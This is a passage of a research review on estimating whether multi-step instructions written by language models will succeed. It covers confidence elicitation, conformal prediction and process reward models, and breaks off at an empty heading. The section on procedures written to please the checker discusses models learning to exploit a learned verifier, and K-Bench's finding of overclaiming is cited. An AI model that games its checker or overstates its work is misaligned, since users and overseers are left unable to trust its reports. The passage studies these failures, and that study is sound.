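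On-track confidence also did not fall as steps accumulated. By the product rule, four steps at 95% confidence each should bring it down to 81%. At the first error, on-track confidence was on average within half a point of the confidence in the latest step. For Qwen, it was 9 points above the product. Multiplying the step confidences outside the model would fix the arithmetic, but the models were as confident in their wrong steps as in their correct ones.

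The models did respond to low confidence estimates inserted from outside. Theron replaced both numbers at the first error with 10% and let the model continue. Compared with inserting 95%, this raised the share of correct final answers from 10.6% to 20.8% for Llama and from 2.0% to 24.5% for Phi-4. But inserting 10% after a correct step lowered Llama's share from 81.8% to 68.8%. Such a warning therefore helps Llama only if at least 56% of the flagged steps are wrong.

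Larger models working as agents gave more useful confidence estimates, but only at the end of a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6, on questions that required web searches or expert knowledge. The agents could make up to 80 searches and page visits, and they stated their confidence at each one. Halfway through runs of at least 11 steps, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. At the final step, average confidence was 65%, still about 34 points above the success rate. The AUROC rose from at most 0.60 at the halfway point to 0.85 at the end.

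Li and colleagues attribute the weak early forecasts to changes of direction. In 87% of the runs on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, the agent abandoned a line of search at least once, and confidence in an abandoned search has little to do with the final answer. Agents changed direction less often on command-line tasks, where actions have lasting effects, and the halfway AUROC there was 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested. Installing software resembles those tasks, so a forecast updated after step 10 of an installation guide may be more useful than the web results suggest. The final-step AUROC of 0.85 probably won't carry over to a guide written in one reply, because by the final step the agents had seen the pages that supported or contradicted their answers.

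A search found no tests that ask models for their confidence in each step of written how-to instructions. The studies described here also don't test the frontier models of late 2026, which may monitor themselves better.

### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes. A program can turn these probabilities into a confidence score without sending the model another request, but many commercial models don't provide them.

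A guide has hundreds of tokens, so its confidence score depends on how the token probabilities are combined. If a 500-token guide has one token with a probability of 50% and all the others are at 99.9%, the average (the geometric mean) is 99.8%, compared with 99.9% for a guide with no doubtful token. The lowest probability, 50%, shows that there is a doubtful token, but a low value can also mean that the model was choosing between "install" and "set up". *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by having the model list several possible next steps, labeled A to D, and then reading its probability for each letter, so that the probability is divided among different actions rather than different wordings of the same action.

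In Li and colleagues' tests, token measures performed worse than stated confidence. The token measures' average AUROCs at the end of a run were 0.66 to 0.70, even with the best way of combining steps for each measure. Token probabilities also don't reveal well-learned mistakes, because a model will assign high probability to an install command without a version limit if that command was common in its training data.

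### Comparing several samples

A tester can also ask the model for ten guides to the same goal and see how often they agree. If eight install TensorFlow 2.10 and two install 2.11, the confidence in 2.10 is 80%. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it requires generating ten times as much text, plus a program or another model that can match steps that are worded or ordered differently.

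Disagreement doesn't always mean error. One guide might create the Python environment with Miniconda and another with Python's own tool, and both could work.

A false belief that appears in every sample is a more serious problem. If all ten guides install 2.11, agreement is 100% and every guide fails. Voting failed for this reason on the hard moves of the block puzzle described earlier. *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, includes rephrasing the question as a remedy for errors tied to one wording. Rephrasing won't help if the model gets the version table wrong under every wording. An outside check, such as looking up the current table or running the guide, can find that error.

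Sampling whole runs also did slightly worse than asking the model to state its confidence. Li and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B and GLM-4.7 eight times on each task. The best measures of agreement between runs had an average AUROC of about 0.82, compared with 0.84 for the confidence stated at the end of a single run. On the expert questions, however, one of the agreement measures did better than stated confidence for both models.

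### Training a separate scorer

A scorer trained on labeled results can learn which signs precede failure, even if the model that did the work doesn't recognize them. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) compared scoring a whole response with scoring each step and taking the worst score. A fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B used a calculator to solve math problems in about five steps each, and answered series of about 13 questions about a text. GPT-5 labeled the results using reference answers. The table shows AUROC for detecting errors.

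| Source of the score | Math, whole | Math, by step | Questions, whole | Questions, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama scorer | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as a judge | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| Token probabilities | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |

Scoring by step helped the trained scorer on both tasks but made GPT-4.1-mini much worse at math. One possible reason is that a single false alarm is enough for a correct solution to be marked wrong.

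Length may again explain part of the large gains on the question series. Only 16% of the series had every answer right, and the lowest score in a series tends to drop as the series gets longer.

Holistic Trajectory Calibration, a method that Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, developed for agents, produces one probability for a whole run. It turns the token probabilities into 48 features, including how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its level at the first and last steps, and the length of the run. The calibrated confidence is

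$$C=\sigma(w_1x_1+\dots+w_{48}x_{48}+b)$$

where the x values are the features, the w values and b are learned from labeled runs, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Such a simple model needs little data. On one set of factual questions, it beat neural networks when trained on 100 to 400 runs. The experiments covered six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and eight test sets. The table compares the agent's stated confidence with the version of the method that drops unhelpful features.

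| Test set | ECE, stated | ECE, calibrated | AUROC, stated | AUROC, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, factual questions | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

Most runs on Humanity's Last Exam failed, so even a constant low forecast would have had a low ECE. The small rise in AUROC is therefore a better measure of what the features added than the large calibration gain.

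A calibrator trained on one kind of task may also fail on another. Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained one on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. It ranked answers about as well as one trained directly on that exam, with an AUROC of 0.645, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.504. A calibrator trained on recipes might likewise rank installation guides fairly well but give probabilities that are far too high. Training on seven test sets together worked better. On GAIA, a set of tool-use tasks left out of the training, this calibrator had an ECE of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for one trained on GAIA itself.

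### Combining confidences that depend on each other

Mavi and colleagues use the lowest step confidence, which can rank guides but doesn't give the probability that a guide works. In the earlier example of 20 independent steps at 97% each, the lowest confidence is 97% but the success rate is 54%.

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, instead measure how much uncertainty a decision inherits from earlier ones. If $Y_t$ is the decision at step t, then

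$$H(Y_t)=H(Y_t\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{t-1})+I(Y_t;\,Y_1,\dots,Y_{t-1})$$

H is entropy, which measures how spread out the possible decisions are. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains once the earlier decisions are fixed. The second, called mutual information, is the uncertainty inherited from those decisions. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose either of two CUDA versions in step 7 and always picks the matching TensorFlow version in step 9. Step 9 looks certain once step 7 is fixed, but it inherits one bit of uncertainty from step 7, equivalent to a coin toss.

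UProp estimates both parts by sampling. At each step it draws ten possible decisions and follows one. It repeats the whole run ten times, so a ten-step task takes 1,000 sampled decisions. It estimates the inherited part from how much the text of the alternatives differed at earlier steps. In a test with five models, including GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek-V3, working as agents in a Linux system, UProp's average AUROC was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best simpler measure. On multi-step questions it was 0.628, compared with 0.593.

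Duan and colleagues treat the sum of the uncertainty at each step, before adjusting for length, as the uncertainty of the whole run, but this sum counts shared uncertainty more than once. In the CUDA example, the model chooses between two equally likely guides, which is one bit of uncertainty, but steps 7 and 9 each add one bit to the sum. The sum may still rank runs well, but it isn't a probability, so it needs a calibrator before anyone can report it as a confidence.

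Dependence also matters when two models check the same answer. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, had pairs of open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters debate questions. When both models give the same answer, with confidences $c_1$ and $c_2$, the combined confidence is

$$c=\sigma\bigl(w\,[\operatorname{logit}(c_1)+\operatorname{logit}(c_2)]\bigr),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(c)=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

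With w = 1, the formula treats the two models as independent evidence, and two confidences of 80% combine to 94%. A lower w accounts for overlap in the models' evidence. The best value of w was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, and its median was 0.65, at which two confidences of 80% combine to 86%. In one set of tests, using a lower w reduced the ECE from 0.100 to 0.055.

The formula suits two opinions about one step, such as two models checking the version number. It would be wrong for successive steps, because adding more steps at 80% would raise the combined confidence. The discount is also an average over many cases, so it can't identify the cases where both models share a false belief.

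### Correcting the numbers afterward

Post-hoc recalibration, which Lin and colleagues applied to their agents' forecasts, costs almost nothing once labeled past results exist. Temperature scaling divides the logit by a number T. Elahi and colleagues' discount works the same way, with T = 1/w. They also use beta calibration, which has three fitted numbers:

$$\operatorname{logit}(c')=a\ln c-b\ln(1-c)+d$$

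Beta calibration reduces to temperature scaling when a = b = 1/T and d = 0. The constant d matters when most attempts fail. Raising T moves a confidence of 77% toward 50% but never below it, so temperature scaling can't match a success rate of 31%, whereas beta calibration with a nonzero d can. The same limit could explain why temperature scaling did poorly on Humanity's Last Exam, where it cut the ECE of one token measure only from 0.686 to 0.436.

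Recalibration does little to fix a poor ranking, so it suits the final-step confidence of Li and colleagues' agents much better than the on-track confidence in Theron's tests.

### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction returns a set of options instead of a single confidence, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. It works in four steps:

1. Collect N past cases with known right answers.
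2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take number (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff, where α is the error rate to allow.
4. For a new case, keep every option whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

With 99 past cases and α = 10%, the cutoff is the 90th-lowest score. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence estimates are poor, but the prediction sets are then larger.

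Applying this separately to each step doesn't extend the guarantee to the whole procedure. Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, calibrated each stage of a language-processing pipeline at 90% and found that all stages were right together in only 86.5% of cases. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into formal logic, points out that the steps also aren't independent cases, because each prompt depends on earlier answers.

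One solution is to divide the allowed error among the steps. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) uses this method, called the Bonferroni correction, because it holds however the errors at different steps are related. For 20 steps and a 10% overall error rate, each step may miss only 0.5% of the time, and setting a usable cutoff then requires at least 199 past cases.

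Both Kotte and Ren et al. instead treat each whole sequence as one case and use its worst step as the score. Nine past sequences are then enough to set a usable cutoff for 90%, although more make it steadier. In Ren et al.'s robot system, the model proposes next steps and the cutoff removes the unlikely ones. If more than one is left, the robot asks a person for help. In their tests, the system needed 10% to 24% less human help than other methods.

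*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to chains of dependent claims. GPT-4 divides a math solution into claims, and GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which. Each claim gets a risk score based on how rarely it appears in five other solutions. The method deletes claims that score above a cutoff, along with every claim that depends on them. It could keep nearly 80% of the claims while making 90% of the shortened solutions free of errors and gaps in reasoning. But when the target was 90%, only 64% of the error-free solutions still contained a correct final answer.

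### Whether the assumptions hold for procedures

Deletion suits a list of facts better than a procedure. If the method removed step 9 of the TensorFlow guide and step 10, which depends on it, the remaining eight steps would be correct, but TensorFlow would not be installed. An empty guide would also satisfy the guarantee. For instructions, marking the doubtful steps or offering alternatives is more useful. GPT-4o also had trouble drawing the graph for solutions with many claims, which could be a problem for a 20-step guide.

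Offering alternatives works only if the person can choose between them. Ren and colleagues assume that the person always picks the right option if it is in the set. This is reasonable when a robot asks which of two bowls its owner meant. Someone who asks for an installation guide usually doesn't know whether to install TensorFlow 2.10 or 2.11, although seeing both might prompt them to look it up. More than one option may also be right. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the method to such cases, but the tester then has to label every correct next step.

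Exchangeability is doubtful for software. A cutoff based on guides written before TensorFlow 2.11 offers no guarantee for later guides, because the same install command now gives a different result. A cutoff based on benchmark goals may also fail for real requests, which are often vaguer.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers only the average across requests. Coverage could be 90% overall but 96% for the four fifths of requests about recipes and 66% for the fifth about software. Calibrating each group separately fixes this if each has enough labeled cases.

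The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of past cases, as *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) notes for its robot method. With one set of 400 cases and a 90% target, the true coverage will usually fall between 87% and 93%. Ren and colleagues allow for this by setting a stricter cutoff, so that coverage meets the target for 99% of such sets.

The guarantee applies to the labels, not to what happens when someone follows the guide. If the judge that labeled the past cases misses faults that depend on outside facts, those faults will get past the cutoff too. A tester can check for this and for changes over time by setting the cutoff with older guides and having people follow a sample of newer ones.

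## Process reward models as step checkers

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each intermediate step of a solution, not only the final result. In principle, it could supply the step probabilities needed to forecast a whole procedure. Most PRMs check solutions to math problems, though researchers have also built them for biology protocols and medical reasoning. Except where noted, the results below concern model-written math solutions, not agent runs or instructions for people.

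### How a PRM is built

1. A language model writes many solutions, and a program splits each one into steps, usually at line breaks.
2. People label the steps, or a model does so by finishing the solution several times from each step.
3. The developers train a language model to predict the label from the problem and the prefix, meaning the steps so far.
4. The trained PRM reads a new prefix and returns a score between 0 and 1.

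In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a process reward model (PRM) on human labels. People marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions from a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first error in each solution. The PRM then chose among many solutions to each of 500 competition math problems, and 78.2% of its choices had the right answer.

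Math-Shepherd, also from 2023, replaced the human labelers with a second model. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how this model, called a completer, finishes the solution several times from a given step. The step's label is the share of these continuations, or rollouts, that reach the correct answer. A later method, OmegaPRM, needs fewer rollouts because it repeatedly halves the range of steps that could contain the first error. If some rollouts from step 10 of a faulty 20-step solution still succeed, it looks for the error after step 10. It needs about five such checks to find the error, instead of 20.

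Rollout labels are easy to produce when an answer key exists. A written guide has no answer key, so each rollout would need either a test on a real or simulated machine or a judge, which makes its own mistakes.

### Two meanings of a step score

A score of 0.9 after step 4 can mean that step 4 is probably correct, or that a solution beginning with these four steps will probably succeed. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses "PRM" for a model that judges the current step and "value model" for one that predicts success. Their scores can differ widely. The first step of a very hard problem may be correct even though the solution will almost certainly fail later, and a wrong step may do no harm if a later one fixes it.

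In the TensorFlow guide, step 5 correctly activates the environment, so a checker of individual steps should score it highly. At the same point, the forecast probability that the printed guide will work should be near zero, because step 9 installs a version that can't use the graphics card.

Some labels mix the two meanings. *AutoPRM* (2024) asked annotators to mark the first step that either contains incorrect reasoning or makes a correct solution impossible unless that step is revised. The second condition resembles the survival labels described earlier. Every later step also counts as incorrect, even if it is sound on its own.

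A "correct" step can mean different things. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks proofs, to find the first step that a solution doesn't justify. ProcessBench, a common test of step checkers, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. LeanPRM's checker should therefore flag some steps too early by ProcessBench's standard. Its early flags rose from 158 to 379 during training, which is consistent with this difference in standards but doesn't prove that it was the cause.

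### What a rollout label measures

If six of eight rollouts from a prefix succeed, the label is 6/8 = 0.75, but the 95% interval for the true chance of success runs from 35% to 97%. A prefix with a true chance of 50% would produce six or more successes about one time in seven. With 75 successes in 100 rollouts, the interval would narrow to between 65% and 83%, but labeling each step would take 12.5 times as many rollouts.

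A soft label keeps the share, 0.75. A hard label turns it into a yes or no, and Zhang and colleagues counted a step as correct if any of the eight rollouts succeeded. If the true chance of success is q, the chance of a "yes" is

$$1-(1-q)^8$$

For q = 10%, this is 57%. A PRM that learned these hard labels perfectly would therefore give 0.57 to a prefix that succeeds one time in ten. That score would be badly overconfident as a forecast, though it might still help find fatal errors.

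Soft labels are noisy but don't have this bias, because the average label over many similar prefixes equals their average chance of success. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains on soft labels to preserve information about uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues found that hard labels worked better for spotting errors once they had removed doubtful examples. The better label therefore depends on whether the score is meant to estimate the chance of success or to spot errors.

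A rollout label also depends on the model that completes the solution. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved about 80% of MATH500 problems on a single attempt, while Llama-3.2-1B solved 23%. A PRM given only the problem produces the same score for both models, so that score can't accurately forecast both models' success rates.

The difference is even greater for a person following written steps, because a rollout replaces the rest of the guide with new text. Suppose a model continues the TensorFlow guide eight times from step 8. Six continuations install version 2.10 and work, and two install version 2.11 and fail. The label is 0.75, but a person following the printed guide, which specifies 2.11, will fail unless they notice and fix the problem. The label also leaves out the person's slips, hardware and patience. To label a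 prefix for human followers, a tester would have to watch several people carry out the remaining printed steps.

### Finding errors and choosing answers

ProcessBench contains 3,400 math solutions with human labels. A checker has to find the first wrong step or conclude that every step is correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the checker's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a checker that approves everything scores zero.

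Zhang and colleagues trained process reward models (PRMs) on labels from different sources and tested how well each PRM chose among eight solutions to the same problem, a method called best-of-8.

| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
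| Model judge, new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, Lightman and colleagues' data | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors but came third at choosing answers. A majority vote among the eight solutions got 66.2%, more than any PRM. Best-of-8 checks only the final answer. Models often reach a right answer through wrong steps, so Best-of-8 doesn't penalize a PRM for missing those errors.

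Like AUROC, best-of-8 depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether they are calibrated. It also compares only solutions to the same problem, so a PRM can score solutions to every hard problem far too high and still select good ones.

### Recalibrating a PRM

Park and colleagues compared PRM scores with the share of rollouts that succeeded. They used six small open-weight models to write and continue the solutions. Their main PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, released by Zhang and colleagues. The table gives four of the results from Park and colleagues. Problems in AIME, a math competition, are generally harder than those in MATH500.

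| Model continuing | Test | Right on one attempt | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH500 | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.094 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 79.9% | 0.098 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AIME | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The scores were mostly too high, especially for weak models and hard problems. Part of this overestimate may come from treating a score for step correctness as a forecast of success.

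To correct the scores, Park and colleagues took 500 other problems and had the model that would be used later write solutions and continue them from every prefix. They then replaced the PRM's output layer with one that predicts three quantiles of the chance of success: 10%, 50% and 90%. For quantile β, a prediction r and an observed share p, the training loss is

$$\beta\max(0,\,p-r)+(1-\beta)\max(0,\,r-p)$$

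For the 10% quantile, the loss is 0.18 when a prediction is 20 points too high and 0.02 when it is 20 points too low. Training therefore pushes the prediction down to a value that the true chance should exceed about 90% of the time.

The ECE of 0.004 is less impressive than it looks because, as on Humanity's Last Exam, nearly every attempt failed. A stricter measure gives every confidence bin equal weight, however few cases it holds. By this measure, the error for Llama-3.1-8B on AIME fell only from 0.458 to 0.399, so the few remaining high scores were probably still far too high. Standard corrections such as temperature scaling did worse than the new method on AIME because they make the same adjustment to equal scores, whatever the problem.

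The correction mattered when the scores determined how many solutions to write. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability C is

$$N=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If each attempt has probability p of being correct, a 99% chance of at least one correct solution takes 7 attempts at p = 50% and 44 at p = 10%. The uncorrected scores were so high that the method generated only about one solution per MATH500 problem, which left Llama-3.2-1B at 23% accuracy. With the corrected scores, it generated about 41 solutions per problem and reached 46%, compared with 48% for a fixed 64 solutions. The original PRM still chose among the solutions, so its ranking was useful even though its probabilities were too high to set the number of attempts.

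Quantiles predicted separately can contradict each other, with the 90% quantile below the 50% one. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, avoid this by learning a single curve that never decreases. Their method improved calibration substantially for PRMs that already ranked solutions reliably. *SCRIBE* (2026) applies a simpler correction to models that use tools. A judge scores each subgoal from 0 to 3, and a lookup table for each type of subgoal adjusts the score based on how often such tasks ended in success. Similar tables could suit installation guides, where choosing a version and running a command probably fail at different rates.

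### BetaPRM and BayesianPRM

A score of 0.75 could come from strong evidence or from a vague guess. BetaPRM, which Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, predicts a mean chance of success μ and a concentration κ that shows how reliable the mean is. Together they define a beta distribution, a curve over the possible chances of success, with standard deviation

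$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

With μ = 0.75, σ is 0.19 when κ = 4 and 0.07 when κ = 40.

BetaPRM trains on the number of successful rollouts, not just their share. Suppose the PRM predicts μ = 0.75 for eight rollouts. With κ = 40, the predicted chance of exactly six successes is 28%, and the chance of exactly two is 0.7%. With κ = 4, the chances are 17% and 3.6%. Training therefore rewards a high κ when μ is close to the observed share and penalizes it when μ is far off.

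The forecast for one person following a guide once is 75% whatever the value of κ. Its value matters more when many people use the same guide. If κ is high, about three quarters of them should succeed, but if κ is low, the share could easily be 50% or 95%.

BetaPRM chose among 16 solutions to each math problem, and many of the problems included images. Averaged over four tests, its choices were right 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more often than a standard PRM's, depending on the underlying model. The selection rule had two extra settings to tune, which may have contributed to the gain. The BetaPRM paper reports no ECE or Brier score.

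Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, later measured both, after training BetaPRM from its public code. They also introduced BayesianPRM, which starts from two sources of error. Let r be the PRM's score, $q_A$ the chance of success with the model that made the training rollouts, and $q_B$ the chance with the model that will actually continue:

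$$r-q_B=(r-q_A)+(q_A-q_B)$$

The first part is the PRM's own error, and the second comes from the change of model. If the score is 0.85 and the two chances are 0.75 and 0.50, the PRM's own error is 0.10 and the change of model adds 0.25. A perfect PRM would remove only the first part.

BayesianPRM makes 20 predictions for each prefix. A small network learns how much weight to give each prediction for a given prefix, and a second adjustment multiplies the weight of each prediction r by exp(−r/0.05), which favors lower predictions. Two predictions of 0.8 and 0.7 that had equal weight before this adjustment then combine to 0.71 instead of 0.75. If all 20 predictions are 0.8, the result stays at 0.8, so the adjustment can't remove an overestimate that they all share. It would also make the forecast worse if the follower were more capable than the model that made the rollouts.

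The table gives averages over four tests with images, using InternVL3-8B to continue the solutions.

| PRM | ECE | Brier score | Right answers, best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.257 | 0.209 | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM | 0.286 | 0.225 | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.186 | 0.173 | 56.5% |

BetaPRM was worse calibrated than the standard PRM but chose correct answers slightly more often, though the differences in accuracy are small enough that chance could explain them. The Brier scores compare each forecast with the share of rollouts that succeeded, not with a single success or failure, so they aren't comparable with most other Brier scores in this report.

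Calibration improved further when the researchers fit the correction to rollouts from InternVL3-8B itself. Average ECE was then 0.126 for BayesianPRM, 0.187 for Park and colleagues' method and 0.290 for temperature scaling. For written instructions, the equivalent data would be results from the kind of people who will use the guide.

### A decision model calibrated with 100 labels

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tests FxAI-DM, a 26-billion-parameter model that returns probabilities for a list of options instead of writing text. The model judged whether each step in ProcessBench was correct, so its scores have the first of the two meanings, the probability that a step is correct. The correction multiplies the logit of each probability by a fitted slope and adds a fitted constant.

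| Checker | ECE, no labels | ECE, 100 labels | Brier score, 100 labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FxAI-DM | 0.073 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.972 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | not given | 0.012 | 0.051 | 0.954 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 0.211 | 0.015 | 0.058 | 0.940 |

With 100 labels, all three checkers were well calibrated, but FxAI-DM was better at separating correct steps from wrong ones, which also gave it the best Brier score. Its ProcessBench F1 was 77.2, compared with 72.2 for the PRM.

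The calibration did not carry over to code. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the correction on math answers and applied it to other subjects, using probabilities for whole answers, not steps. The ECE was 0.074 on general knowledge questions but 0.142 on code. Before the correction, only 74% of code answers with a score above 0.9 were right. Refitting with 100 labeled code answers lowered the ECE to 0.090.

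Agnihotri and Kapoor explain that a model reading code without running it can't detect the unusual case that will make a hidden test fail. The version limit in the TensorFlow guide is just as hard to detect from the text.

### From step scores to a verdict on the whole

A PRM returns one score per step, but a reader needs one verdict on the guide. Common choices are the lowest score, the product of the scores and the last score. They can lead to different decisions, as with these three invented guides:

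| Guide | Step scores | Lowest | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten steps at 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| B | three steps at 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.73** | 0.90 |
| C | 0.98, 0.60, 0.98, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.56 | **0.99** |

Guide A ranks first by lowest score, guide B by the product of the scores, and guide C by last score. The right rule depends on what the scores mean.

If each score is conditional on all earlier steps being correct, the product rule described earlier applies. Lightman and colleagues used the product for this reason, and *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) does too. Under this condition, the lowest score is only an upper limit on the chance that every step is correct. It is close to the product when nearly all the doubt concerns one step, as in guide C, but it does not reflect the combined effect of the many small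 risks in guide A.

If each score forecasts the final result from the text so far, the last score is the right one to use, because it is based on the whole text. Multiplying these forecasts counts the same risk repeatedly. If the forecast is a 90% chance of success after each of ten steps, the product is about 35%.

Averaging the scores is also common, and both BetaPRM and BayesianPRM use a version of it to choose among solutions. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that averaging worked better than taking the lowest score or the sum for filtering training examples, where one badly scored step shouldn't decide the outcome. But one bad step is often enough to make a guide fail, and an average can hide it. Guide C averages 0.91, slightly more than guide B, even though guide C's second step is doubtful.

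A tester can avoid choosing a rule by training a separate output for the whole procedure, as *BioPRM* (2026) does for biology protocols.

### Noisy labels, repairs and new subjects

Even careful labelers disagree about some kinds of steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for models that search documents before answering. It measures agreement between labelers with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that give an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeler had to decide whether the step added useful information. Formal checks can also mislabel steps. In one LeanPRM example, a mathematically sound step was labeled "incorrect" because its translation into Lean named a theorem in a form the software didn't accept.

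A PRM may also misjudge steps that repair an earlier error. Lightman and colleagues' labels stop at the first error, and Zhang and colleagues removed the steps after it, so PRMs trained this way are not trained on repairs. Suppose someone adds a step to the TensorFlow guide that replaces version 2.11 with 2.10 if no graphics card appears. The guide now works, but step 9 still lowers its overall score if that score is the product of the step scores or the lowest of them. The last step's score could reflect the repair, but only if the PRM has learned to recognize repairs.

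Ranking seems to carry over to new subjects better than calibration does. Lightman and colleagues' PRM chose among 100 solutions to each of 234 recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition math, and got 72.9% right, compared with 61.3% for a majority vote. FxAI-DM separated right answers from wrong ones well on hard math problems, with an AUROC of 0.89, but its scores were too high on average, at 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were right.

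The choice of training examples can cause similar problems. Lightman and colleagues deliberately gave their labelers wrong solutions that the current PRM rated highly, because those were the most useful for training it. Scores calibrated on such a collection would probably be too low for ordinary solutions, which contain fewer errors.

### Procedures written to please the checker

Choosing the guide with the highest score can spoil calibration even if nobody tries to fool the checker. Suppose half of all goals are easy and half are hard, and that 90% of guides for easy goals work, compared with 40% for hard goals. The checker gives a high score to 80% of the guides for easy goals and 20% of those for hard goals. Overall, 80% of high-scoring guides and 50% of the others work, so scores of 0.8 and 0.5 are perfectly calibrated.

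Now a model writes ten guides for each goal and keeps one with the highest score. Almost every easy goal gets a guide that scores 0.8, but so do 89% of the hard goals. Only 66% of the chosen guides with that score work, so the score is now 14 points too high, even though the checker hasn't changed.

Training a model to earn high scores from a PRM can do more damage, because the model may learn to produce whatever the PRM wrongly approves. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this objection to PRMs in general and prefers fixed program checks, which don't rely on learned judgment. Such checks suit parts of an installation guide, such as whether two version numbers match, but can't cover every possible error in a step.

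A model trained against a checker doesn't always learn to exploit it. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 rounds with FxAI-DM's whole-answer probabilities as the reward. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy, with no sign that the model had learned to fool the checker. This was one short run on math problems, with a small model and a much larger checker. For written guides, a tester would have to repeat the calibration on guides the model writes after training, using only those that the checker selects.

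## Laboratory protocols

A reader can check a math solution from the page alone, but the correctness of a laboratory protocol also depends on what happens to the materials, which the text only partly shows. For example, a step that says to spin a tube and discard the liquid is correct if the next step uses the solid at the bottom, but it ruins the experiment if the next step uses the liquid.

Protocols also leave out details that an experienced person fills in. *BioMARS 2.0* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns written protocols into actions for laboratory robots. One protocol's instruction for changing the medium, the liquid that feeds the cells, was only "Medium is changed every other day". The system expanded this into removing the old medium from a dish, adding fresh medium from a particular bottle and putting the same dish back in the incubator. The protocol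 gave no volume, so the system left that field blank.

A correct protocol can also look very different from the reference. O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues (2023), in *BioPlanner*, point out that a single line and several paragraphs can both correctly describe the same technique. The checker usually doesn't know whether the experiment will work, because finding out may take days in the laboratory. A tester can run an installation guide on a virtual machine, but testing most protocols requires materials, equipment and a person.

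Clear writing is not good evidence that a protocol is correct. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran nine models as agents on 178 real scientific requests of many kinds. Model judges gave the work an average of 7.33 out of 10 for communication but 6.22 for scientific accuracy, and noted overclaiming in 31.4% of their assessments.

### What counts as an error

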